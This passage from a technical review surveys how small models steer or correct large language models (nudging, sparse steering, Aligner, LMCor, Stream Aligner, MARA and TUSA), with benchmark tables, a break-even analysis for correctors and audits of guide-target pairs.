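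In these tests, the value model was as large as the target. The researchers also used a 4-billion-parameter value model to steer Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter one to steer Llama 3.1 8B. These smaller value models also worked well, often while steering an even smaller share of tokens.

### Where alignment training acts

Whether a model refuses a request depends mostly on how its answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers gave untuned models 330 harmful requests and forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. The researchers also compared tuned and untuned models' predictions on harmful answers and found the largest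 differences in the first few tokens.

Yang and colleagues found a similar concentration on other tasks. In their measurements, alignment training reduced the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five overall, but about tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2, at the start of some answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeated the nudging experiment with a 70-billion-parameter target and found that most of the insertions came early.

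But later parts of an answer matter too. Sparse steering selected positions early in answers to harmful requests, and positions spread much more evenly through answers to ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues' method also tends to understate later changes, because the untuned model always continues the tuned model's text. By the middle of the answer, that text has already set the tone and structure, so agreement there doesn't show that the untuned model would have reached the same point by itself.

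Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also changes few tokens, but they are of a different kind. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared an untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two versions trained this way. As the untuned model worked on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the researchers replaced its token with the trained model's wherever their predictions differed substantially. With the weaker trained version, replacing about 4% of tokens, or 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching that version's own score. With the stronger version, replacing about 8% raised it to 44%. Conversely, putting 29 of the untuned model's tokens into each of the weaker version's answers brought accuracy back down to 8%.

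The trained models' preferred tokens at these positions were usually already among the untuned model's top three, so training mostly changed which of several plausible steps the model took. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning changed what the model said and how it presented it, while reinforcement learning changed a very small set of words tied to calculation and reasoning.

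Low confidence is a good but imperfect guide to these positions. On mathematical text, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change from reinforcement learning, and that the change closely followed the untuned model's entropy. *ACLArena* (2026) found that later training stages mostly altered predictions at uncertain positions. However, the stronger model in *Sparse but Critical* also reversed some choices that the untuned model had been confident in, and a method that intervenes only when the target is uncertain would miss those.

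### Does the small model only set a format?

In these results, the target may already be able to do the task, with the small model only getting it to answer in a suitable form. The best evidence for this comes from Gemma 2 27B. In Fei and colleagues' test, with no examples in the prompt, it solved 6.7% of GSM problems alone and 74.6% with nudging. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, the same untuned model solved 82.6% with four worked examples in its prompt. The examples raised the score at least as much as the small model did, so most of nudging's gain here can't be new mathematical ability. Some of the original failures may not have been mathematical, because Fei and colleagues graded the last number in the response, and untuned models often invent further questions after answering.

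Weak-to-Strong Decoding has also been tested with a drafting model that is better at the task than the target. Pilot-3B solves 77.3% of GSM problems, while Gemma 2 2B solves 33.6%. When Pilot-3B drafted the openings, Gemma's score rose only to 39.1%. If Pilot-3B had been passing on its skill, the score should have risen much further. *Well Begun is Half Done* itself attributes the method's benefit to style. In 90 of 100 sampled answers, the handover came either inside a detailed answer or while the draft was still analysing the question, when the target could continue in the same style.

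A fixed prompt is a useful control because it can set a style without a small model. Lin and colleagues wrote one with three example answers. When Fei and colleagues compared it with nudging on Gemma 2, the prompt scored 4.45 out of 5 on open-ended requests and nudging scored 4.41. But on the eleven standard tests, the prompt averaged 59.8 and nudging averaged 70.3, so words chosen for each question seem to help. The three examples were conversational, however, and a prompt with worked problems might have done as well as nudging.

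In *Sparse but Critical*, a few dozen tokens tripled the accuracy on hard mathematics problems, which shows that a few words can redirect a line of reasoning as well as change layout and tone. But those tokens came from a trained model of the same size as the target, so it remains unclear whether a much smaller model could choose the right words.

### Compared with adding log-probabilities at every token

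Nudging is faster than proxy-tuning because it calls on the small model only occasionally. On 100 GSM problems, Fei and colleagues' implementation of nudging took 286 seconds and proxy-tuning took 5,330. Both ran through an API that reprocessed the text at every call, which especially slows a method like proxy-tuning that makes several calls per token. The 15% overhead reported for nudging is for a version that stores earlier computations. Weak-to-Strong Decoding took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long per token as the target alone. Sparse steering requires more computation. With a value model as large as the target, steering 20% of tokens roughly doubles the computation, and steering all of them multiplies it by about ten.

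Nudging also averaged five to ten points higher than proxy-tuning. But Fei and colleagues' version of proxy-tuning considered only tokens that all three models ranked in their top 100. With Gemma, more than half of the gap came from the letter puzzle, and proxy-tuning did better on all three arithmetic tests.

Models that exchange words don't need a shared vocabulary, as long as the program switches between models only at word boundaries. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that even the tuned and untuned versions of one model sometimes split text differently, especially around punctuation, so its method never switches models in the middle of a word.

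Nudging, however, can make a different kind of error. In the invented example about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, adding the log-probability difference produced "Paris", although the target's most likely word was "1955", with probability 0.5, and the small tuned model's was "Boston". With a threshold of 0.4, nudging would keep the target's "1955". With a threshold of 0.6, it would use the small model's "Boston", because nudging doesn't subtract the mistakes the small model had before tuning. Nudging works well when the small model writes earlier words, such as "the city of", and leaves the name to the target.

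The rule cannot distinguish these two situations. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* objects that nudging lets a general-purpose guide override a specialised target on technical words as readily as on connecting ones, and Gan and colleagues found that guides often struggle at the same positions as the target. Fei and colleagues give their own example, a request for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The untuned Llama 2 70B made a fair attempt, with "young, yummy, yogic, yodeling", before it began repeating itself, but with nudging it wrote "You are a helpful assistant."

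## Before-and-after trials of small models that rewrite large models' answers

A corrector can replace the target's whole finished answer, including the parts that were right, so it can do far more damage than a guide that writes only some of the words.

### Learning to edit

To build the corrector Aligner, Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B chat and paid annotators then improved the answers according to written principles, leaving unchanged any that already met them. This produced about 50,000 triples of question, original answer and improved answer. Ji and colleagues then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the small model to predict the improved answer from a prompt containing the question, the original answer and an instruction to make the answer more helpful and harmless.

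The model first learns to copy, using triples in which the "improved" answer is identical to the original. After this warm-up it tends to leave text unchanged, and further training teaches it when to make corrections. The warm-up worked best with between 10,000 and 50,000 examples. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the trained corrector's activations that controlled how much it changed the original answer. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could move the output gradually from a near-copy to a heavy revision.

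Editing may be easier than answering because the draft already supplies most of the facts and wording. Ji and colleagues argue that the corrector's job can therefore be limited to human values, which is why a small model might be enough. The argument is convincing for tone and safety, since a model can remove an insult or add a warning without being able to write the rest of the answer. It is less convincing for reasoning errors, because the corrector has to detect a wrong step even when it is fluently written.

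A corrector can be trained without corrections from a stronger model. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier method, Self-Correction, which generates many outputs, scores them, and trains a separate corrector to turn lower-scoring outputs into higher-scoring ones. A corrector trained on one generator's outputs worked about as well on a larger generator as a newly trained corrector did. This approach needs a reliable way to score outputs, which is easier to find for programs than for advice.

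### What Aligner's bound proves

Ji and colleagues justify the training with an inequality. The target and corrector together can reach an improved answer by way of any draft the target might write:

p_combined(improved) = sum over all drafts of p_target(draft) × p_corrector(improved, given draft)

One of those drafts is the original answer in the training triple. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for that draft. Taking negative logarithms gives

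−log p_combined(improved) ≤ −log p_corrector(improved, given original) − log p_target(original)

The left side is the loss that developers would minimise if they used supervised fine-tuning to train the combined system to write the improved answers. The last term doesn't depend on the corrector. Training the corrector reduces the other term on the right, which lowers an upper limit on the combined system's loss.

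The inequality holds whatever the "improved" answer contains, so it doesn't show that the rewrite is better than the original. Any improvement has to come from the people and models that wrote the corrections. If the annotators had made every answer worse, the same training would lower the same limit, and the system would learn to write worse answers.

The limit can also be far above the actual loss. If the target gives each token of a 100-token draft a probability of one half, the last term alone is about 69. That term is larger still when a different model wrote the draft, as was usually the case here, because a model like GPT-4 would very rarely write exactly what the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote.

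### Merging several drafts

LMCor, the 250-million-parameter corrector in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, takes as input a question and five drafts from a large model, four generated by sampling and one by greedy decoding. It learns to produce the reference answer from these. In one illustration, where the task is to correct a sentence, it starts from the first draft and takes "American" from the second and "the Nobel" from the third.

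The trial covered four tasks and included a control in which the same small model was fine-tuned on the same examples without the drafts.

| Task and measure | Large model alone | Small model alone | Corrector, one draft | Corrector, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Describing restaurants from data (ROUGE-L) | 45.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
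| Summarising news (ROUGE-L) | 22.4 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 30.7 |
| Translating English to German (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |

F0.5 measures both finding errors and avoiding false corrections, with more weight on the second. The other measures count overlap with reference texts. The large model was the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, except in translation, where it was a model with only 2.9 billion parameters.

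The corrector beat the large model on every task, but the control showed that the small model did not always need the large model's drafts to do so. On restaurant descriptions, the corrector scored 7.8 points above the large model, and the small model without drafts scored 7.2 points above it. On news summaries, the drafts made the small model slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the drafts' poor quality. Combining the models helped most clearly on grammar, where each scored about 60 alone and they scored 62.5 together.

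Rewriting drafts can also do better than choosing among them. An oracle that always picked the draft closest to the reference would have scored 50.4 on the restaurant task, three points below the corrector. However, the method needs a lot of training data. With 1,000 grammar examples, the corrector did worse than the large model alone, and it needed about 10,000 to do as well.

### One corrector for eleven models

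LMCor learns one task at a time, while Aligner is a general-purpose corrector. Ji and colleagues trained versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each, without further training, to the same 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4 and crowdworkers compared the answers before and after correction. The score is

(wins − losses) ÷ (wins + losses + draws)

where a win means that the judge preferred the corrected answer. A score of 20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, or 20 wins and 80 draws. It measures how often the correction helped, and says nothing about how much.

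The paper gives two averages for the 7-billion-parameter corrector's effect on helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results. Both are correct, but they cover different tests. The higher one is the average for two dialogue datasets, one of emotional messages (82.5%) and one of conversations to summarise (55.2%). The lower one is the average for BeaverTails (27.6%) and HarmfulQA (16.1%), two sets of mostly harmful or sensitive questions. The paper's average for harmlessness, 23.8%, also comes from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

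| Target | Emotional messages | Dialogue summaries | BeaverTails, helpful | HarmfulQA, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, harmless | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | −1.2 |
| Claude 2 | 90.4 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 | 2.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 99.4 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 95.6 | 98.8 | 19.9 | −5.7 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
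| Llama 2 70B chat | 95.0 | 70.1 | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 82.5 | 55.2 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 4.0 |

In one of the emotional messages, a parent complained that their daughter had watched forbidden videos. Alpaca advised taking away her tablet, while the corrector wrote a paragraph that acknowledged the parent's anger and suggested an honest conversation. A judge looking for empathy will nearly always prefer the corrector's answer, so a score near 100% on these messages is less impressive than it looks. Summarising depends less on tone and more on understanding the text, and there the gains for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were small.

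Some of the gain may also come from longer answers, if the judge favors them. Correction increased the average length of GPT-4's answers from 80 to 128 and of Claude 2's from 26 to 90. But it shortened Llama 2 70B's from 286 to 210, and most of that model's scores still rose. Human judges who checked four of the targets gave scores close to those GPT-4 gave.

Only six of the three correctors' 231 scores are negative. GPT-4's answers became slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA with all three correctors, and the 7-billion-parameter corrector made three models' answers less helpful on HarmfulQA. The largest fall was 6.6 points, for Llama 2 70B chat. With 700 questions, the standard error is up to about four points, so none of these falls is conclusive, but they suggest that a corrector can make a stronger model's answers worse.

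The best-known result is on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the 2-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, above GPT-4o's 57.5%.

### Whose judgement the corrector passes on

The small corrector learned what a better answer looks like from people and much stronger models, so its improvements to Alpaca 7B's answers reflect their judgement. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the training corrections, people wrote 27% and Llama 2 70B chat wrote 7%. GPT-4 was also the main judge, so the corrector may have learned to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4 prefers, as the guides in weak-to-strong search may have done.

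That explanation applies less obviously to GPT-4 itself, which can hardly gain from a weaker model that imitates its own corrections. But GPT-4 was told to follow a set of principles when it wrote those corrections, and it doesn't necessarily apply them when it answers a question without being told to. With the corrector, its answers may follow the principles by default, as they already could when it was asked to follow them.

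A comparison with self-critique supports this. Ji and colleagues asked several models to criticise and revise their own answers, which tests whether revision of any kind would have helped as much as the small model's.

| Target | Helpfulness, self-critique | Helpfulness, Aligner 7B | Harmlessness, self-critique | Harmlessness, Aligner 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 26.9 |
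| Alpaca2 7B | 30.1 | 36.6 | 14.4 | 58.9 |
| Beaver 7B | 12.8 | 15.4 | −11.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 15.0 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Self-critique improved the helpfulness of GPT-4's answers more than the corrector did. The corrector's main advantage was in harmlessness, where it beat self-critique on all four models. So if a strong model's answers become more helpful after correction, that is poor evidence that the small model contributed anything the strong model couldn't have done itself.

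Ji and colleagues also compared corrected answers from Alpaca 7B with answers from copies of the model fine-tuned in the usual ways. On one dataset, the corrected answers scored 23.1% for helpfulness against supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% against DPO, with almost no difference in harmlessness. A corrector can therefore compete with retraining, at least when the target is no larger than the corrector. Developers can also train the target on corrected answers, making the corrector a kind of weak supervisor.

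### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as it appears. The target writes a sentence, the small model copies or rewrites it, and the target continues from the result, using its own ability to build on the corrected step. A corrector that waits for the finished answer may instead have to repair everything that followed from an early mistake. Unlike Aligner, Stream Aligner requires a service that lets users continue a partial answer.

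The training corrections again came from strong models (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Qwen1.5 110B Chat). A 2-billion-parameter corrector made Llama 2 70B chat's answers more helpful and more harmless. The size of the helpfulness gain is unclear, because the abstract gives a maximum of 41.2% and the results section gives 76.1%. After many rounds of correction, the answers became wordy and less helpful, while harmlessness kept rising.

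On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's accuracy by about 3.5%. Lou and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter corrector from the same model as the target, and after 15 rounds it raised accuracy by 3.6%. The small corrector's size evidently did not limit the gain. Because a corrector no stronger than the target did about as well, the gain may come from training on corrected solutions to similar problems rather than from anything particular to small models.

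### Correctors of 2026

Recent systems try to identify what is wrong with an answer before rewriting it. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) trains a router that assigns each answer to one of six types of harm, such as violence or social bias, or to none. An answer with no detected harm goes to the user unchanged, and any other goes to a corrector trained for that harm. The router and correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the target itself. This lets them reuse computations the target has already made, but the method can't work with a model whose owner keeps its weights private.

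*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and uses the supporting and contradicting evidence to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. A language model then rewrites the answer, given the doubtful claims and the evidence. The system keeps the new version only if a larger share of its claims has support.

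Using Llama 3.3 70B, this method raised the share of supported claims from 78% to 97% on a set of everyday explanations containing many errors. But the same model also graded the results, so the system chose revisions by the same measure later used to evaluate them. On history questions, where the original answers were usually at least 89% accurate, the gains were close to zero, and most rival methods made the answers less accurate.

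That version relies on large models. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a 5-billion-parameter corrector on 14,017 examples from the system to rewrite an answer in a single call. They measured relative gain, the change in the share of supported claims divided by the average of the shares before and after. When Llama 3.3 70B assessed the answers, the small corrector's gain was 0.25 and the full system's was 0.27. When gpt-oss-120b assessed them, the gains were 0.08 and 0.36. How well the small corrector appears to work therefore depends heavily on the assessor.

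Human reviewers looked at 30 of the full system's corrections and found that it had fixed 67.4% of the false claims but lost or altered 27.7% of the true ones. The originals averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so the average correction fixed about 1.6 false claims and lost or altered about 1.2 true ones.

### When correction breaks even

Whether a corrector helps depends on how often the target is already right. Suppose that the target is right with probability a, and that the corrector fixes a share f of its errors and breaks a share b of its right answers. Accuracy after correction is

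a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a gives the change, (1 − a) × f − a × b. This is positive only if

f / b > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is 1.5 when the target model is correct 60% of the time and 19 when it is correct 95% of the time. A hypothetical corrector that fixes 40% of errors and breaks 5% of correct answers has a fix-to-break ratio of 8. The table shows its effect on 100 answers from targets of different accuracy.

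| Target's accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 16 | 3 | +13 |
| 75% | 3 | 10 | 3.75 | +6.25 |
| 90% | 9 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 2 | 4.75 | −2.75 |

The same corrector helps the weakest target model a lot but harms the two strongest. Strong models are hard for weak correctors to improve because they have few errors to fix and many right answers to damage. If a target model is already 95% accurate, a corrector that breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lower its accuracy even if it fixes every error.

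*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule and applies it to 500 arithmetic problems. One model solved each problem alone, then again after seeing another model's worked solution. This setup differs from rewriting, but fixed and spoiled answers are counted the same way. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of the problems alone. After seeing solutions from a Mistral model that solved only 34.6%, it fixed 32 of its 81 errors but spoiled 114 of its 419 right answers, so its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Its ratio of f to b was about 1.5, and it needed 5.2 to break even. Seeing Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy to 85.2%.

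Mistral's solutions fixed 40% of Llama's errors, which looks encouraging if one counts only the fixes. The rates of fixing and breaking answers also depend on what information the reviser receives. In another of Reitich's tests, a model revised 357 working programs and broke 28. When it also received material written by another model, it broke 100.

Strong models face the same difficulty when they revise their own work. In published results that Reitich re-examines, GPT-4 first solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, but only 183 after reviewing its answers. It must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and it had only nine errors to fix. When the researchers told it which answers were wrong and it revised only those, its score rose to 195. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that the effect is especially important for reasoning models, which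 already answer most questions correctly.

Newer models vary in how much they improve their answers by reviewing them. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation undermine a recommendation based on it. When reviewing their own choices, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31 errors and introduced 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra fixed 17 and introduced 15. Aligner's scores can't be broken down this way because they give only the difference between wins and losses.

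### Over-correction in translation

Evidence on small correctors' unnecessary edits comes from translation, where researchers can compare every word with a professional's revision. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained models with 600 million to 4 billion parameters to correct machine translations. They measured the share of a translation that would have to change to match the professional version, so a lower score is better.

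All three small models made Google's translations of English literature into Sinhala worse. The original translations scored 25.0 (lower is better), while the corrected ones scored 25.4 with the best model and 30.8 with the worst. As the break-even rule predicts, the result was different on much poorer translations from another system, where the 1-billion-parameter model helped, lowering the score from 59.2 to 56.9.

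The rule doesn't fully explain the results. English-to-Marathi translations were about as good as the literary Sinhala ones, yet the same small model improved them. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't learn when to intervene in the Sinhala texts because professional editors had mixed necessary corrections with matters of taste, so similar sentences were edited differently. If they are right, consistent training examples could improve a corrector's ratio without making the corrector larger. Aligner's examples, which came from people and two different models, may also have been inconsistent.

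The models' confidence was little help in telling good edits from bad ones. On the literary texts, the 1-billion-parameter model gave its correct edits an average probability of 0.81 and its unnecessary ones 0.80. Across three Sinhala datasets, there were two to five unnecessary edits for every correct one.

### Keeping the good edits

A simple remedy is to make the model more likely to copy. Wijesiri and colleagues did this by reducing the probability of any word that didn't appear in the nearby part of the original translation. On the poor Sinhala translations, this improved the score from 56.9 to 55.2. On the literary ones, it only brought the 1-billion-parameter model's score back to that of the unedited text. Relaxing the penalty where the model was confident gave worse results than applying it everywhere.

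In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, Kishore (2026) builds a similar restraint into training. A module with 34 million parameters adjusts the logits of a frozen 4.65-billion-parameter model, and a KL penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the frozen model's predictions. Scores on a 60-question exam rose from 7 to 32, with no loss on two general tests. But all 60 questions were in the training data, so the module may have memorised answers.

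A more selective remedy is to let a model rewrite freely, then undo its bad edits. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) does this for computer transcripts of scanned historical documents, which contain errors. Here the roles are reversed, with a large model making the corrections and a small one checking them. The program compares the large model's version with the original transcript and divides the differences into separate edits. The small model, which has 600 million parameters and was trained on about 130,000 edits labelled as helpful or harmful, then keeps or reverses each edit.

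Fonseca Cacho gave an 8-billion-parameter model the exact location of every error and asked it to replace only those passages. The error rate rose from 2.75% with no correction to 5.62%. Having the same model rewrite the whole text and then undoing every edit outside those locations worked better than keeping all its edits. The model apparently corrected errors better when it could rewrite them in context, even though many of its other changes were unwanted.

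The learned gate reduced the error rates of all five rewriting models in the main test by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points. The share of texts that correction improved, minus the share it made worse, also rose by 15 to 25 points with the gate.

In the break-even calculation, a gate multiplies f by the share of fixes it keeps and b by the share of damage it lets through. If a gate kept 90% of the fixes and 20% of the damage, the invented corrector's ratio of f to b would rise from 8 to 36, enough to help a target that is right 97% of the time. But gates also make mistakes, which do more harm when most of the edits are good. When Fonseca Cacho applied a gate to the winning entry in a transcription competition, the error rate rose from 0.50% to 0.65%.

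## Audits of many model pairs and the failures they reveal

When researchers keep a method fixed and vary the guide, the target and the task, the results depend heavily on which models they use.

### Nine pairs on six benchmarks

Gan and colleagues audited nudging, in which a small tuned model (the guide) supplies the next word wherever the prediction of a larger untuned model (the target) is uncertain. They used three guides with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and three targets with 8 or 9 billion, all from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They tested all nine pairs on six benchmarks covering arithmetic, exam questions, science, truthfulness and two kinds of safety test.

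The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four cross-family pairs on 100 GSM arithmetic problems.

| Guide and target | Share of tokens from guide | Target alone | Nudged | Nudged, guide capped at 15% | Blended | Developer's tuned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama | 22% | 11 | 27 | 25 | 31 | 87 |
| Qwen, Gemma | 23% | 32 | 54 | 46 | 56 | 86 |
| Gemma, Llama | 15% | 11 | 59 | 55 | 60 | 87 |
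| Llama, Gemma | 10% | 32 | 67 | 58 | 67 | 86 |

All four pairs improved on the untuned target, but the Gemma guide raised Llama's score three times as much as the Qwen guide did. Other combinations lowered scores. One untuned target answered 58% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly alone and scored at least seven points lower with every guide in the main experiment. When Qwen guided Qwen, results fell on all six benchmarks. The untuned Qwen3 models already wrote much like chatbots in the sparse-steering experiments, so the Qwen target may have had little to gain from a smaller model in the same family.

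Gan and colleagues first suspected that these failures occur when the guide suggests words the target would hardly ever use, leaving it unable to continue sensibly. But they found no significant correlation, on any benchmark, between performance and how often the guide's suggestion was among the target's 50 most likely tokens. Qwen's suggestions often overlapped with Llama's predictions and still worked badly, while Gemma's overlapped less and worked well. Each correlation rests on only nine pairs and would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so the data rule out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

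The share of tokens from the guide was a better predictor. Pairs in which the guide wrote more tended to score lower, and the correlation was significant on three of the six benchmarks. Results were generally poor when the guide wrote more than about 20% of the text.

### Whether too much guidance causes the failures

Gan and colleagues explain the pattern as a chain reaction. The guide often performs poorly at the same points as the target, so it suggests a wrong word. The target then continues from the mistake and becomes less certain, which triggers the guide again. In their example, a plus sign in place of a minus sign leads to a wrong answer, and 28% of the tokens come from the guide, compared with 12% when the guide is reliable.

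Question difficulty could produce the same correlation without any chain reaction. When questions are hard for a target, it is uncertain more often, so it calls on the guide more and also makes more mistakes. Every pair answered the same questions, but the questions may have been harder for some targets than for others.

Comparing guides on the same target removes this problem. In the table, Llama answers the same arithmetic problems with two guides. The Qwen guide wrote 22% of the tokens and the pair scored 27, while the Gemma guide wrote 15% and the pair scored 59. The guide must therefore have caused the difference in scores, but the number of interventions may not have, because a poor guide could both lower the score and leave the target more uncertain.

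To test whether frequent intervention causes poor results, Gan and colleagues ignored the guide once it had written 15% of the tokens. All four pairs in the table did worse, and they conclude that frequent intervention is a symptom of bad guidance, not the cause of the poor results. The test is rather crude, since the cap removes help from the later part of an answer, and in nudging the guide also determines when the answer ends.

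The paper's sensitivity tests also bear on whether more guidance is harmful. With the Qwen guide and Llama target, they varied the confidence threshold below which the guide takes part, so a higher threshold means more guidance. Scores on all three benchmarks tested were highest at the highest threshold, 0.5, whereas one would expect them to fall if more guidance were harmful. However, the arithmetic score at 0.4 was only 12%, although the paper elsewhere reports 29% for what appears to be the same set-up. A better experiment would ignore a random selection of the guide's suggestions on each question, which would change the amount of guidance while keeping difficulty and guide quality the same.

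The 20% mark is still useful as a warning. Anyone trying a new pair can measure the guide's share on 100 questions in a few minutes, and look for another guide if the share is high and the answers are poor. But the 20% figure comes from the same nine pairs it describes, and may differ for other models.

### Blending two uncertain models

Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' predictions at uncertain points instead of simply using the guide's word:

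p_blend = α × p_guide + (1 − α) × p_target

The weight α is the guide's highest token probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities. The program adds a bonus of at most 0.1 if the target also assigns a high probability to the guide's choice. It then picks the most probable token in the blend.

Suppose the target gives "subtract" a probability of 0.35 and "add" 0.15, while the guide gives "add" 0.40 and "subtract" 0.30. Nudging would insert "add". BlendIn sets α to about 0.55, which gives "subtract" 0.32 and "add" 0.29, so "subtract" remains more likely. If the guide instead gave "add" 0.90, α would rise to about 0.73 and "add" would become much more likely than "subtract". BlendIn therefore protects against the guide's low-confidence errors but not its high-confidence ones.

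The measured benefit is small. The largest improvement, reported in the abstract as 50%, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100 on XSTest, which checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Scores on that benchmark are hard to interpret because nudging with the Qwen guide and Llama target scored 3% on the 100-question sample and 52% on the full set. On the full test sets, blending did not change scores on GSM and raised them by at most two points on TruthfulQA and XSTest, well within the margins of error.

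A stricter rule accepted a word from the guide only if the target also ranked it highly and the guide was more confident than the target. It did worse than nudging, scoring 41% rather than 66% when Gemma guided Gemma on GSM. Both rules use confidence as a stand-in for being right, and no version of the audit found a reliable way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Qwen guides also did more harm than Llama guides in Ding and colleagues' chunk-level search, but their tree search avoided most of the harm. A poor result can therefore reflect how a method uses a guide as well as the guide itself.

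### How far a four-million-parameter guide generalises

In *Token-level Accept or Reject*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a guide with 4 million parameters to steer a target with 8 billion. In their method, MARA, the target ranks its likely next tokens, and the guide goes down the list until it accepts one or only the last candidate remains. In one set of tests, 66–74% of the accepted tokens were the target's top-ranked token, and over 95% were among its top three.

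Such a small guide can work because its input is the target's internal representation of the text so far and the candidate token, rather than the raw text. The target has therefore already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text. But the guide can only be used with targets whose internal representations are the same size.

Zhang and colleagues tested two guides on targets that the guides hadn't been trained with. The table gives wins minus losses against the unguided target, as a percentage of all comparisons, averaged over three sets of mostly safety-related questions. An answer wins only if it scores higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and mixed results count as ties.

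| Guide trained with | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7 | 33.5 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 8.4 |

The Llama guide kept almost three quarters of its benefit on a closely related Llama model and less than a quarter on the Mistral models. But it helped Mistral v0.3 as much as that model's own guide did, so the Mistral models may have had less to gain. The evidence of poor transfer is clearer in the other direction, where Llama 3.1 gained 45.7 points from its own guide and only 6.7 from Mistral's.

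These conditions also favour the method, because the same two 7-billion-parameter Beaver reward models were used to train the guides and to score the answers. The guides may have learned features that only these reward models score highly.

### Skipping half of the guide's decisions

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, found that the entropy of MARA's guide was close to its maximum on most tokens, on general questions as well as safety tests. Entropy for a choice between two options is highest when both are equally likely, at the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A guide that accepts a token with probability 0.55 has an entropy of 0.688, and MARA acts on that slight preference just as it would on a strong one.

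TUSA uses the same guide but ignores many of its decisions. It multiplies the guide's certainty by a measure of how rare the candidate token is in ordinary documents, so common words like "the" score low. If the score falls below a moving threshold based on the last ten tokens, TUSA keeps the target's token. This skipped roughly half of the interventions, although the proportion varied between models and tasks.

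On the combined measure of helpfulness and harmlessness, TUSA beat MARA in 14 of 15 comparisons on safety questions, by up to 15.6 points. Most of the improvement was in helpfulness, which rose by an average of 11.6 points. Harmlessness fell in nine of the 15 comparisons, including eight of the nine with Mistral models. With Mistral v0.2 on one dataset, helpfulness rose by 28.9 points and harmlessness fell by 19.6. MARA had made the Mistral models safer but somewhat less helpful, and intervening less seems to partly reverse both changes. On general instructions, helpfulness and harmlessness both improved on average.

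Zhu and colleagues also compared TUSA with skipping the same number of tokens at random. TUSA did better by 6 to 12 points on average, depending on the dataset, so it matters which tokens are skipped. Certainty may matter less than word rarity in choosing them. With certainty alone, the gain over MARA was at most 4.5 points across six settings, compared with 4.5 to 11 points for the full method.

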